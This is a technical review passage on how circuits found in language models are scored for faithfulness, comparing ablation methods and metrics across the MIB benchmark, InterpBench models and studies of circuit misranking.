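The circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) has four tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes them in detail, including the number of prompts in each set.

| Task | What the model has to do | Language models | Training prompts | Public test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Name the indirect object | GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B | 10,000 | 1,000 |
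| Arithmetic | Add or subtract numbers of up to two digits | Llama | 34,400 and 17,400 | 1,000 each |
| Multiple choice (MCQA) | Pick an object's colour, which the prompt states | Qwen, Gemma, Llama | 110 | 50 |
| ARC | Answer school science questions, in an easy and a harder set | Gemma (easy only), Llama | 2,251 and 1,119 | 1,188 and 586 |

Mueller and colleagues keep a pairing of model and task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right. The benchmark also has a private test set, which researchers can use only by uploading their circuits to a public leaderboard. Its IOI prompts contain names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

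Every prompt has a fixed partner, a similar prompt that calls for a different answer. To test a circuit, the benchmark's code replaces the signals from everything outside the circuit with those the model computes on the partner. This is resample ablation with the partner chosen in advance, usually called counterfactual ablation. The benchmark uses it for every faithfulness score, regardless of which replacement method was used to find the circuit.

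The fifth model is a small InterpBench-style transformer with a known IOI circuit. According to the *MIB* project page, the highest and lowest possible faithfulness scores are unknown for an ordinary model, but a known circuit makes it possible to compute an AUROC over its edges.

### One ratio, two summaries

Let *m* be the score (logit) for the right answer minus the score for the partner's answer, averaged over prompts. The faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a model *N* is

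$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m*(∅) is the value when nothing is kept and every signal comes from the partner. Suppose the intact model prefers the right answer by 3, and with everything replaced it prefers the partner's answer by 3, so that *m*(∅) is −3. A circuit that prefers the right answer by 2.4 scores 5.4/6, or 0.9. Wang and colleagues' formula would give it 80%. The two scales differ most for a circuit with no preference at all, which gets 0.5 here and 0 there.

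A search method ranks the edges, and the ranking yields a circuit of any size. MIB measures faithfulness at fixed shares of the edges, from 0.1% up to 50%, and knows the value at 100% in advance because the whole model scores 1. It then summarises the curve in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

Here *C*ₖ is the circuit that keeps a share *k* of the edges. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. In practice both are sums over the measured circuit sizes. The table gives two made-up curves.

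| Share of edges kept | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First method | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Second method | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.11 | 0.37 |

Each interval contributes its width times the average height at its two ends. For the first method, CPR is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.91. The second method does worse at 10% and then overshoots, since half of the edges give a stronger preference for the right answer than the whole model has. The overshoot improves the method's CPR but worsens its CMD, so the two metrics disagree about which method is better. Arad and colleagues suggest CPR for finding circuits that do the task well, and CMD for explaining the algorithm the model uses. CMD is more relevant to a test of mechanism, because a circuit can overshoot by leaving out components that push against the right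 answer, and those components are part of how the model works. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit includes heads of this kind.

A little algebra helps in reading the published figures. The area between a curve and 1 can't be smaller than the gap between the curve's average height and 1, so for any one set of circuits

$$\text{CMD} \ge \left|1 - \text{CPR}\right|$$

EAP-IG, in the version that interpolates between inputs, has a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2 IOI. No single curve can have both values, so they must come from two different rankings of the edges. One ranking is probably by signed score and the other by absolute value, because a method for finding helpful edges should drop the harmful ones, while a method for reproducing the model's behavior should keep them. CPR and CMD therefore evaluate different circuits, and a method with good values for both may not have found any circuit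 that does well on both.

Both summaries also give little weight to small circuits. The measured sizes are spaced roughly logarithmically, but the area uses a linear scale, so circuits with up to 2% of the edges cover only 2% of the axis. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, calculate that a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25 merely because faithfulness rises from roughly 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it. That agrees with the random baseline's CMD of about 0.75.

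The effect is more serious for good scores than for bad ones. Suppose a method's circuits have zero faithfulness up to 2% of the edges and perfect faithfulness from 5% on. Its CMD on MIB's grid is 0.034, which rounds to 0.03 and would put it level with the best baselines. In GPT-2 small, 2% of the edges is about 650, while the hand-found IOI circuit that Conmy and colleagues used has 1,041. A method can therefore have a near-perfect CMD even if its circuits fail completely at about 60% of the size of the hand-found one.

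### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson argue that one of the three replacements in MIB's comparison is the right one in general. They start by asking what the best performance is that the model could have achieved on a task without a given component. "Without" means that the replacement must carry no information about the current prompt. They call any such method a total ablation, which includes replacing with zeros, means or ordinary resampling.

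Optimal ablation replaces component *A* with the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\text{Loss}\big(M_A(x, a),\ M(x)\big)\right]$$

where *M* is the model and *M*_A(*x*, *a*) is its output on *x* with the component set to *a*. The proof that no total ablation does less damage takes a few lines. Any replacement drawn without looking at the prompt is a random choice among constants. Its expected loss is the average of those constants' losses, and an average can't be lower than the best of the values it averages. Li and Janson conclude that any extra loss under another total ablation comes from spoofing, the false information that the replacement brings in. The best constant removes just as much information about the prompt and does less damage.

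The toy model from the first section shows the differences. C outputs A + B − 3, or zero if that is negative. Suppose A is always 2 and B is 0, 4 and 6 on three prompts, so C outputs 0, 3 and 5. The loss is the squared error, averaged over the prompts.

| What replaces B's output | C's output | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 11.3 |
| Resample from the three prompts | 0, 3 or 5 | 8.4 |
| Mean (3.33) | 2.33 | 4.3 |
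| Best constant (3.67) | 2.67 | 4.2 |

No constant value for B gives a loss below 4.2, because A and C alone don't distinguish the three prompts. Resampling B gives twice that loss, but by Li and Janson's argument, only the 4.2 measures B's importance.

The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation. The partner prompt depends on the original prompt and usually shares most of its tokens, so its activations can contain information that the task needs. Li and Janson still regard counterfactual ablation as the best of the earlier methods where a good partner exists, because a closely matched partner rarely disrupts the model's processing. When they ranked GPT-2 small's components, the ranking from optimal ablation was the closest to the one from counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907.

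Li and Janson also compared whole circuits, scoring each with the same ablation they used to find it. At 1,000 edges, their best IOI circuits from optimal ablation had 32% less loss than those from counterfactual ablation, 62% less than those from mean ablation and 88% less than those from resampling. Optimal ablation was also the only choice that made the hand-found IOI circuit look nearly as good as possible for its size. With the others, a search could find smaller circuits with about 85% less loss than the hand-found one. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, arguing that people chose the hand-found circuits with a thorough understanding of the model. This is weak support, because people used ablation to find those circuits.

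The word "canonical" is also a bit stronger than the proof supports. The proof shows which ablation answers Li and Janson's question, but researchers may have another question. Someone who wants to know which parts of a model carry the choice between "Mary" and "John" has a good reason to swap only that and keep everything else. With a learned constant, as with a mean, the test also leaves out whatever is the same on every prompt. And a circuit test uses one learned vector for each ablated node, all trained together to make the circuit do well, so some of the recovered performance could come from the training and not from the circuit.

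The joint training also takes a lot of compute. The best constants depend on which edges the circuit keeps, so a search that considers thousands of circuits would need to learn new constants for each one. Li and Janson say this rules out optimising ACDC or EAP for optimal ablation directly. Their own search method, uniform gradient sampling, avoids this by learning the constants and the circuit together. It gives each edge a probability of belonging to the circuit, samples which edges to keep, and sometimes blends an edge's normal signal with the constant to get a gradient. With counterfactual ablation, it found an IOI circuit of 385 edges, 52% fewer than the smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable loss.

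MIB uses a version of optimal ablation that takes less compute. EAP needs a replacement for every node before it finds a circuit, so MIB has to learn the constants beforehand and can't fit them to the circuit EAP later finds. MIB then discards the constants and tests that circuit with counterfactual activations. Its scores for "optimal ablation" therefore show how well pre-learned constants work inside EAP's formula. They don't test Li and Janson's claim that circuits should be judged by optimal ablation.

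### One search, three replacements

This is the only comparison in the literature on known circuits that keeps the search method fixed on a trained model and changes only the replacement. The table gives Mueller and colleagues' results for EAP, followed by other methods that use counterfactual activations. The CMD and CPR columns are for IOI in GPT-2 small.

| Search method | Replacement during the search | CMD (0 is best) | CPR (higher is better) | AUROC on the known circuit |
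|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Counterfactual | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.73 |
| EAP | Mean | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| EAP | Optimal constant | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| EAP-IG over inputs | Counterfactual | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG over activations | Counterfactual | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.81 |
| Exact edge patching | Counterfactual | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.28 |
| Random ranking | None | 0.75 | about 0.25 | 0.44 |

Counterfactual activations score far better than the other two replacements on CMD but slightly worse on AUROC, which measures how well the true edges are recovered. A researcher who used CMD to judge edge recovery would therefore choose the replacement that recovered the true edges least well.

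The CMD result also holds in models other than GPT-2. EAP has a lower CMD with counterfactual activations than with means in all 11 combinations of model and task, counting addition and subtraction as one task. The margin is 0.26 on IOI in GPT-2, but only 0.03 on IOI in Qwen and 0.02 on the harder science questions in Llama. Optimal constants, which have scores for only three combinations, come last on IOI in GPT-2 and second on the other two.

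CPR is less consistent. Counterfactual activations score highest in nine of the 11 combinations, but on IOI in Qwen they score 0.26, about the level of a random ranking, while means score 0.71 and optimal constants 0.70. Means also score highest on IOI in Llama, with 0.98 against 0.85 for counterfactual activations.

### Does the scoring favour its own kind?

Mueller and colleagues give one reason for the CMD result. They evaluate every circuit with counterfactual ablation, which favours circuits found with the same ablation. An edge may do little harm when it carries its average signal but a lot of harm when it carries evidence for the wrong name. EAP with means would leave such an edge out of the circuit, and the evaluation would then feed the wrong name through it. MIB does not include scores for the same circuits with means outside them. If EAP with means came out ahead on those scores,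 the 0.29 would reflect a mismatch between the search and the evaluation rather than a worse circuit.

A bias in the faithfulness test can't explain the AUROC column, though, because computing AUROC involves no ablation. The search using counterfactual activations came last on the known circuit, even though one would expect it to do best on AUROC too. Its ablation matches the resampling that SIIT uses to train and check circuits, and searches on the Tracr models did better when their ablation matched the one behind the correct edges.

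One possible reason is that a fixed partner prompt shares most of its tokens with the original prompt. EAP gives a score of zero to any edge that carries only what the two prompts have in common. An average over many prompts differs from the original prompt in more ways, so it could give such an edge a nonzero score. Mean ablation would then have an advantage if the known circuit contains such edges. Nobody has checked whether it does, but it would be easy to compute how much each true edge's signal changes between the prompt and its partner.

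The simplest possibility is that the AUROC gaps are noise. They come from a single small model. If that model has the same six layers of four heads as the IOI model in InterpBench, it has 1,108 edges by Hanna and colleagues' way of counting, and only a small fraction of them are true. AUROC is an average over the true edges, so each one counts for a lot. With 20 true edges, moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers AUROC by 0.05, which is the whole difference between counterfactual activations and means. (The 20 is an assumption for the sake of the example.)

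The other rows support this reading. The two versions of EAP-IG use the same replacement and have the same CMD, yet their AUROCs differ by 0.10, twice the gap between counterfactual activations and means. So on this model, changing where the method takes its gradients affects AUROC more than changing the replacement does. The model may also be unusual. Plain EAP's median AUROC was well above 0.9 in the rerun reported in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, against 0.73 here, though differences in scoring could explain part of that gap.

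The reversal is therefore poor evidence that ablating with means finds true edges better than ablating with counterfactual activations. Still, the tenfold difference in CMD on GPT-2 came with no corresponding advantage on the known circuit, so the CMD gap by itself doesn't establish that counterfactual activations identify the mechanism better. This evidence is indirect, because the CMD and AUROC scores come from different models. MIB doesn't report faithfulness on the known-circuit model, where one could compare the two scores for the same ranking of the same edges.

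### Exact patching scores below random

Exact edge patching has the strangest results in the table. It directly measures what EAP estimates, by replacing one edge's signal at a time with the partner's and running the model. On GPT-2 IOI, it beats EAP, as expected, and has the best CMD and CPR in the table. On the known circuit, however, its AUROC is 0.28, below both the random baseline (0.44) and EAP (0.73).

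Exact patching needs a separate run for every edge, so Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it, which makes the scores noisier. Noise tends to move a ranking's score towards 0.5, not below it, so it could produce a score of 0.28 only by chance. How likely that is again depends on the number of true edges. A random ranking of 1,108 edges would score 0.28 or less about one time in twenty if five edges were true, and less than one time in a thousand if twenty were.

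A second possible cause is that the method scores edges one at a time. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, show that this can be badly misleading in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small. Patching the main name-copying heads alone has an effect of only 0.14, because the backup heads compensate, compared with 0.74 for the backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues then held components downstream of the patched ones at their normal values to prevent compensation, and averaged over many choices of what to patch and hold. The order reversed, and the main heads had an effect of 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

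The same thing could happen in the known-circuit model if nodes outside the circuit act as backups, which the original SIIT algorithm does little to prevent. But EAP also scores edges one at a time, and it does well on this model. Exact patching also has excellent faithfulness on GPT-2, where the backups are known to exist. Scoring edges one at a time could therefore be part of the explanation only if something about this model makes exact patching fail but not EAP, which approximates it, and it is hard to say what that would be. Saturated attention heads usually have the opposite effect, making EAP worse without affecting exact patching.

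A third possibility is that exact patching's ranking is reversed. Reversing a ranking turns an AUROC of *x* into 1 − *x*, so exact patching would then score 0.72, almost the same as EAP's 0.73. A wrong sign in the scores for this one model would cause a reversal. A legitimate ranking by signed effect might also cause one, if patching the true edges tended to raise the measured quantity instead of lowering it. The match may be a coincidence, but comparing the signs of the two methods' scores edge by edge would take a few minutes, and should come before any conclusion that exact patching is worse than guessing at finding true edges.

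### What later entries add

The BlackboxNLP workshop, a yearly meeting on interpreting language models, ran a competition on MIB in 2025. Arad and colleagues report that three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. The organisers evaluated all the entries with counterfactual ablation, and none has a score on the known circuit. The competition produced better faithfulness scores but no new evidence on whether the circuits are right.

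Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods. Their best entry averages the edge scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and Edge Pruning initialised with EAP-IG's scores. On the private test set, it raised the average CPR over three combinations of model and task from 1.59 to 1.83. Its average CMD was 0.03, the same as plain EAP-IG's. They chose the settings for Edge Pruning by minimising CMD minus CPR on validation prompts, so they tuned it directly on the benchmark's own metrics.

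The organisers' summary makes the entries look somewhat better on CMD than this. Its figures for EAP-IG over inputs match those Mondorf and colleagues give for the public test set, but its figures for the entries are from the private set. EAP-IG's CMDs on the private set are slightly lower, at 0.02, 0.01 and 0.05 instead of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.08. Differences this small are hard to interpret anyway, since Mondorf and colleagues say they couldn't reproduce the published baselines exactly.

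Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), whose paper has the same main title, kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how edges are chosen from them. They found that an edge's score can be positive on some samples of prompts and negative on others. They resampled the training data, discarded edges whose sign wasn't stable, and reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the strongest positive edges. They also used integer programming to choose all the edges together instead of adding the best ones greedily. This gave some of the lowest CMDs in the competition, but a worse one than EAP-IG on multiple choice in Llama (0.45 compared with 0.14). The instability of the signs is another reason to examine them in exact patching.

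The third team scored whole paths from input to output. Its CMD on IOI was 0.02 in GPT-2 and 0.57 in Qwen. A method's good score on one model evidently doesn't guarantee a good score on another, even with the same task and ablation, which is a reason for caution about columns that cover only one model.

Most work since the competition has continued in the same direction. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the gradients in EAP and EAP-IG with RelP, which changes how the signal flows backwards through the network, and reports CMD on Llama. Matryoshka Attribution, by Arora and colleagues, took first place on the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, while the runner-up scored 1.95. It learns a score for every edge by gradient descent. Each training step picks a random circuit size, blends counterfactual activations into the edges that score too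 low to be included, and adjusts the scores to increase the model's preference for the right answer. The training therefore uses the same ablation as CPR and the quantity that CPR measures.

An average CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits score the right answer above the wrong one by a margin several times larger than the intact models do. By the inequality above, the same circuits must have an average CMD of at least 4.6, compared with about 0.75 for a random ranking. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of CPR and propose another measure, compactness. It measures how often the circuit scores the right answer higher by any margin, which can't exceed 100%, and averages this over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale so that small circuits matter.

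Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their method, JuntaLearner, with the circuits that Arora and colleagues released, using MIB's public test prompts. JuntaLearner learns which sets of components have the largest effect when patched together. It had the better CMD and also did better on two measures that ablate the circuit instead of its complement. The first measures how much task performance is lost, and the second measures how much that loss exceeds the average loss on other tasks. These measures can identify a circuit that is sufficient for a task but that the intact model hardly relies on. They still depend on which values replace the circuit's own, and JuntaLearner, like Matryoshka Attribution, takes the replacements from a counterfactual prompt.

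## When faithfulness prefers a wrong circuit of the same size

A search can return a poor circuit because the search method is weak or because the score guiding it favors the wrong circuits, and comparing search methods doesn't easily separate the two causes. In October 2026, Geng and colleagues published an experiment that involves no search. They built pairs of circuits of the same size, measured how well each circuit reproduces the model's answers, and checked which one in each pair got the higher faithfulness score.

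### Building rivals for a reference circuit

Ten of the experiment's 14 tasks use InterpBench models, which the study identifies only by number. The other four use circuits that people found by hand in language models: IOI, completing years (Greater-Than), completing Python documentation (Docstring) and spelling out acronyms (Acronym).

InterpBench's evaluation keeps or ablates whole nodes, whereas Geng and colleagues wanted to ablate edges. Keeping only the edges that the benchmark lists can drop signals that its node-based evaluation preserves, so they kept every outgoing edge of every node in the circuit. This makes the reference circuits much larger. In task 113, 30 listed edges became 587. They checked that each converted circuit gives the same answers as the original under all three ablations, and used the ten largest that passed. InterpBench's IOI model isn't among them because they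 couldn't resolve its conversion.

Each candidate is the reference circuit with some of its edges, chosen at random, replaced by the same number from outside it. For Acronym, heads are swapped instead of edges. The swaps range from one edge to 75% of the circuit, with 30 random candidates at each level, so most tasks have 180 candidates.

Each circuit then gets two scores. Faithfulness, *F*, is the negative KL divergence between the model's output distribution and the circuit's, averaged over 100 validation prompts, so 0 is the best possible value. Geng and colleagues computed it three times, filling the complement with donor activations, means or zeros. The other score, *Q*, is the share of answers on 100 other prompts that match the intact model's. On Greater-Than, an answer counts if the year is late enough. *Q* uses resampling, with three donors per prompt, whichever ablation *F* uses.

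### What counts as a misranking

Call the circuit with the higher *Q* the better one, *B*, and the other the worse one, *W*. The score misranks the pair if

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{and}\quad F(W) > F(B)$$

Suppose a model chooses between two answers on each of ten prompts and always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.9. The table shows two invented circuits of the same size. For simplicity, each circuit is assumed to behave the same on the validation prompts as on the test prompts.

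| Circuit | Probability it gives the model's preferred answer | *F* | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.6 on all ten prompts | −0.23 | 100% |
| W | 0.9 on nine prompts, 0.3 on the tenth | −0.08 | 90% |

W has the higher faithfulness and the lower *Q*, so this is a misranking. But the example doesn't depend on a bad replacement value. KL divergence compares whole distributions, while *Q* depends only on which answer is ranked first, so the two can disagree under any ablation. B isn't obviously the better account of the model either, since W matches the model exactly on nine prompts out of ten. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures needn't agree, and ask whether choosing circuits by *F* substantially lowers *Q*. The size of that loss therefore matters at least as much as the misranking rate.

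### Known circuits against damaged copies

The table shows how often the score misranked a known circuit and one of its candidates. The figures in brackets are the average loss in *Q*, in percentage points, from following the score in those cases. The last row pools the published counts for all ten InterpBench tasks.

| InterpBench task | Resampling | Means | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 1.1% (0.07) | 0.0% | 71.7% (61.29) |
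| 111 | 5.0% (0.29) | 15.6% (0.95) | 77.2% (5.43) |
| 58 | 2.8% (0.34) | 0.6% (0.41) | 35.0% (54.63) |
| 97 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All ten | 2.8% | 4.7% | 30.5% |

The errors under resampling are tiny. Each InterpBench circuit's *Q* rests on 2,700 answers (100 prompts, nine positions and three donors), and the median loss of 0.11 points amounts to three answers. None of the 50 errors lowered *Q* by as much as five points, compared with one of 84 under mean ablation and 364 of 539 under zero ablation. Since the better circuit is judged by *Q* alone, some of the smallest errors may be cases where the known circuit scored better on *F* and the altered one scored better on *Q*.

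A score that ranks the known circuit correctly is not necessarily useful in a search, which also has to compare candidates with each other. On Task 97, the score never misranked the known circuit against a candidate, but it misranked 4.5% of pairs of candidates under resample ablation, 9.9% under mean ablation and 18.2% under zero ablation.

Candidates with only one swapped edge are a weak test of whether a score detects the mechanism. In task 93, the converted circuit has 111 edges, of which InterpBench lists 13, so a single random swap removes a listed edge only about 12% of the time and otherwise leaves the whole listed circuit in place.

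The heavily edited candidates are more informative, because a circuit missing at least half of the known circuit's edges is almost certainly wrong, whatever one thinks of *Q*. The ten tasks have 570 such candidates. The published counts add up to 180 candidates misranked against the known circuit by zero ablation, and none by resampling or mean ablation. In task 93, zero ablation got worse as the damage increased. It misranked 10 of the 30 candidates with one swapped edge, 25 of the 30 with a fifth of their edges swapped, and all 30 with three-quarters swapped. Those last candidates match the model's answers 11% of the time on average, compared with 99.9% for the known circuit.

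This is the clearest evidence from known circuits against using zero ablation to choose between circuits. It gives little reason to prefer mean ablation over resampling or the reverse, because both rejected every badly damaged circuit.

### Confident mistakes

A circuit that has lost most of its parts and spreads its probability across the answers can score better than a mostly correct circuit that is occasionally confident in a wrong answer. A likely reason is that KL divergence penalises confident errors heavily. On a task with 11 possible answers, a circuit that spreads its probability evenly has a divergence from the model of at most about 2.4 (the natural logarithm of 11), whatever the model's answer. The divergence has no upper limit for a circuit that gives almost no probability to the model's answer. In a quarter of the zero-ablation errors on known circuits, the preferred circuit's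 divergence was lower by 48 or more, so the other circuit must have given almost no probability to answers that the model favoured.

Geng and colleagues also scored the same runs by the logit difference and the probability difference between right and wrong answers, and both scores support this explanation. In task 93, zeros misranked 129 of 180 candidates with KL divergence, but only 13 with logit difference and 15 with probability difference. So the known circuit probably still favoured the right answers more than most candidates did, and KL divergence penalised it for a minority of extreme errors.

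The next table pools the published counts for pairs of a reference circuit and a candidate.

| Score | Known circuits: resampling | Means | Zeros | Hand-found circuits: resampling | Means | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 2.8% | 4.7% | 30.5% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 25.1% |
| Logit difference | 6.6% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 4.6% | 7.9% | 32.7% |
| Probability difference | 2.4% | 3.8% | 15.9% | 18.1% | 6.2% | 52.9% |

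Zeros have the highest misranking rate in every row, but how much worse they are depends heavily on the score. With logit difference, their disadvantage on the known circuits comes entirely from task 111. On the other nine tasks, zeros and resampling each misrank 79 of 1,589 pairs. Logit difference still isn't a safer choice in general, because Geng and colleagues define it as the circuit's own margin, not how close that margin is to the model's. Like CPR, it therefore gives higher scores to circuits that overshoot the model's margin.

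### IOI reverses with the score

On the IOI circuit, which was found by hand, mean ablation looks worse than zero ablation. With KL divergence, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of the candidates against the published circuit, with an average loss of 6.6 points of *Q*, while zero ablation misranked 3.9%. Most of the errors with mean ablation involved moderate edits. It misranked 25 of the 30 candidates with 5% of their edges swapped, but none of those with half swapped.

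The order reverses with the other two scores. With logit difference, mean ablation misranked 5.0% of the IOI candidates and zero ablation misranked 78.9%. With probability difference, the figures are 3.9% and 79.4%. The circuits and prompts are the same throughout, so mean ablation is worse than zero ablation on IOI under only one of the three ways of comparing outputs. Miller and colleagues had already warned that faithfulness scores reflect researchers' methods as well as the circuit, and here the choices of ablation and score interact strongly enough to reverse a conclusion.

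The hand-found circuits are also an uneven standard of comparison. Under resampling, the IOI circuit matches the model on 99.0% of answers, the Acronym circuit on 87.7%, and the Docstring circuit on only 34.0%. Docstring also accounts for 109 of the 114 errors behind the 18.1% in the table.

### How far to trust *Q*

Because *Q* uses resampling, it favours resampling over means and zeros, much as MIB's counterfactual scoring favours searches that use counterfactual activations. Geng and colleagues keep *Q* the same when they change the ablation behind *F*, so their rates can't be used to tell how resampling would compare with means if *Q* used means.

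They defend *Q* by pointing out that all ten known circuits score at least 97% on it. A measure that rejected known circuits would be useless, so this is some support, but it is weak because SIIT trained these models with joint swaps of the same kind. The fall in *Q* as the edits get larger is better evidence. In task 93, the average falls from 99.9% for the known circuit to 92.9% after one swap and 10.8% after the largest edits. Task 111 is an exception. There, *Q* falls only from 97.3% to 90.2% even with three-quarters of the edges replaced, so a high *Q* on that task is very weak evidence that the circuit is right.

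A more serious problem appears when the candidates come from a search method. Geng and colleagues ran EAP-IG 30 times on each task and cut its circuits to the size of the reference. These circuits had a higher average *Q* than the known circuit on nine of the ten InterpBench tasks and tied it on the tenth. On tasks 2, 58 and 103, EAP-IG found 85 distinct circuits with an average *Q* of 100%, compared with 97.8%, 98.8% and 99.4% for the known circuits. When the complement was set to zero, the known circuit got the higher faithfulness score in all 85 comparisons, and the study counts all of them as errors.

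Those 85 may not be successes for someone who wants to recover the planted circuit, because the EAP-IG circuits might contain every edge that InterpBench lists, plus extra edges that are more useful than the unlisted ones in the converted reference. Comparing the lists of edges would settle this, but the study compares only behaviour. Geng and colleagues say that their result concerns behaviour, and that matching a model's outputs doesn't show that a circuit has recovered the model's mechanism. The heavily edited candidates, where the labels and *Q* agree, are therefore stronger evidence about mechanisms than the overall rates.

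### Choosing among the results of a search

In the same experiment, Geng and colleagues measured misranking among circuits returned by search methods, which are the ones researchers actually choose from. They ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and edge subnetwork probing 30 times each on every task, with different prompts each time, and compared circuits from the same method. On the four language-model tasks, resampling with KL divergence misranked from 13.2% of pairs for edge subnetwork probing to 24.4% for EAP-IG. On InterpBench, the range was 2.5% to 16.2%.

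These rates are higher than for the randomly edited candidates, where resampling misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of candidate pairs on the same four language-model tasks. But the losses are smaller, with a median of 0.67 points for the language-model searches (two answers out of 300 on IOI). Only 36 of the 959 errors were losses of five points or more. Repeated runs of one method tend to return circuits of similar quality, which are easy to misrank. A researcher who uses resampling to choose among them will often pick a worse circuit, though usually only slightly worse.

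Pooled over the four methods, mean replacement misranked 27.6% of the language-model pairs and zero replacement misranked 41.2%, compared with 18.0% for resampling. About a quarter of the errors with zero replacement lost at least five points. Errors can occur even when several scores agree. Across the three ablations, KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all ranked the same worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons.

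### Putting some of the model back

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. Two circuits may respond differently to the artificial inputs that ablation gives them, and the one that is less disrupted by them scores higher even if it reproduces the model less well.

To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs from the search results and restored some of the signals that ablation had replaced. They left both circuits unchanged. For each pair, the procedure was:

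1. Group the edges outside the circuits by the node that receives them.
2. Pick a random set of groups, starting with 80% of them, and give their edges the signals from the intact model's run on the same prompt.
3. Recompute the faithfulness of both circuits on the validation prompts. If the order is now right, check whether the same restoration also corrects it on the held-out prompts.
4. Make ten attempts at this level, then ten each at 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%, drawing the smaller sets from a larger one that worked where possible.

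At least one restoration corrected the order on both sets of prompts in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 that had used resampling. In 60 cases, a restoration at the 5% level was enough, typically restoring 17 edges into one node. So real activations from another prompt can still be unsuitable inputs for a circuit, and a few of them can determine which circuit scores higher.

The 96% is weaker evidence for context distortion than it sounds. Geng and colleagues selected cases where the score was wrong on both sets of prompts and the loss was at least 0.5 points. This is a reasonable way to exclude flukes, but it means the figure doesn't describe misrankings in general. They also allowed up to 50 attempts per case and counted a case as a success if any attempt reversed the order. If each attempt had a one-in-ten chance of doing so, 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once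 99.5% of the time. The real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. Checking on new prompts shows that a reversal is stable, but not that it happened because the right signals were restored.

A useful control would be to apply the same restorations to pairs that the score already ranks correctly and count how often the order becomes wrong. If that happened nearly as often as restoration corrects a wrong order, the experiment would show only that rankings are fragile. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls. They also warn that restored signals can supply information that the circuit wouldn't compute itself, so they don't offer restoration as a new way to score circuits.

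Context distortion is still a plausible cause of the misranking, because changing only the replacement values often changes which of two fixed circuits scores higher. It is unclear how much of the misranking comes from distortion, how much from noise in the scores of nearly tied circuits, and how much from the difference between comparing distributions and comparing answers.

### Testing one circuit against a standard

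An alternative to ranking circuits is to ask whether a single circuit meets a fixed standard. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, propose three strict statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should do better than the full model on about half the prompts, and worse on the other half.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is knocked out, the remaining model's score on a prompt should carry no information about the full model's score.
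- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

They applied the tests to the two Tracr programs from the earlier comparisons and to four circuits researchers had found in trained models. The induction circuit in a small two-layer model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

| Test | X-Proportion | Reverse | Induction | IOI | Greater-Than | Docstring |
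|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

(The main results give Docstring a pass for minimality, but an appendix lists it among the failures and reports that fewer than half of its edges were significant.)

The compiled circuits do much better than the discovered ones, but this result, which Shi and colleagues take as support for the tests, is fairly weak support. A compiled circuit gives exactly the same output as its model, so neither ever does better, and the equivalence test can't run. The two passes in the first row are by design. More generally, the rest of a Tracr model does nothing, so these circuits show that the tests accept a perfect circuit under ideal conditions, but not whether they would reject a slightly wrong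 one. Testing damaged copies of the Tracr circuits could help to answer that.

The induction circuit's good results are also hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues used donor prompts to test the other three discovered circuits, but they tested this one with zeros because Conmy and colleagues had found it with zero ablation. The induction data set has only 40 sequences, and a circuit passes the independence test when the test detects no relationship, which is more likely with little data. Shi and colleagues say they didn't study how often their tests miss a real failure.

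They also compared circuits with random ones, which is an easier test. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than most random circuits, even when the random ones contained 90% of the model's edges, so their scores are very unlikely to be luck. But this doesn't show that they would score higher than a close rival, and in Geng and colleagues' experiment, close rivals are the circuits that faithfulness orders least reliably under resampling.

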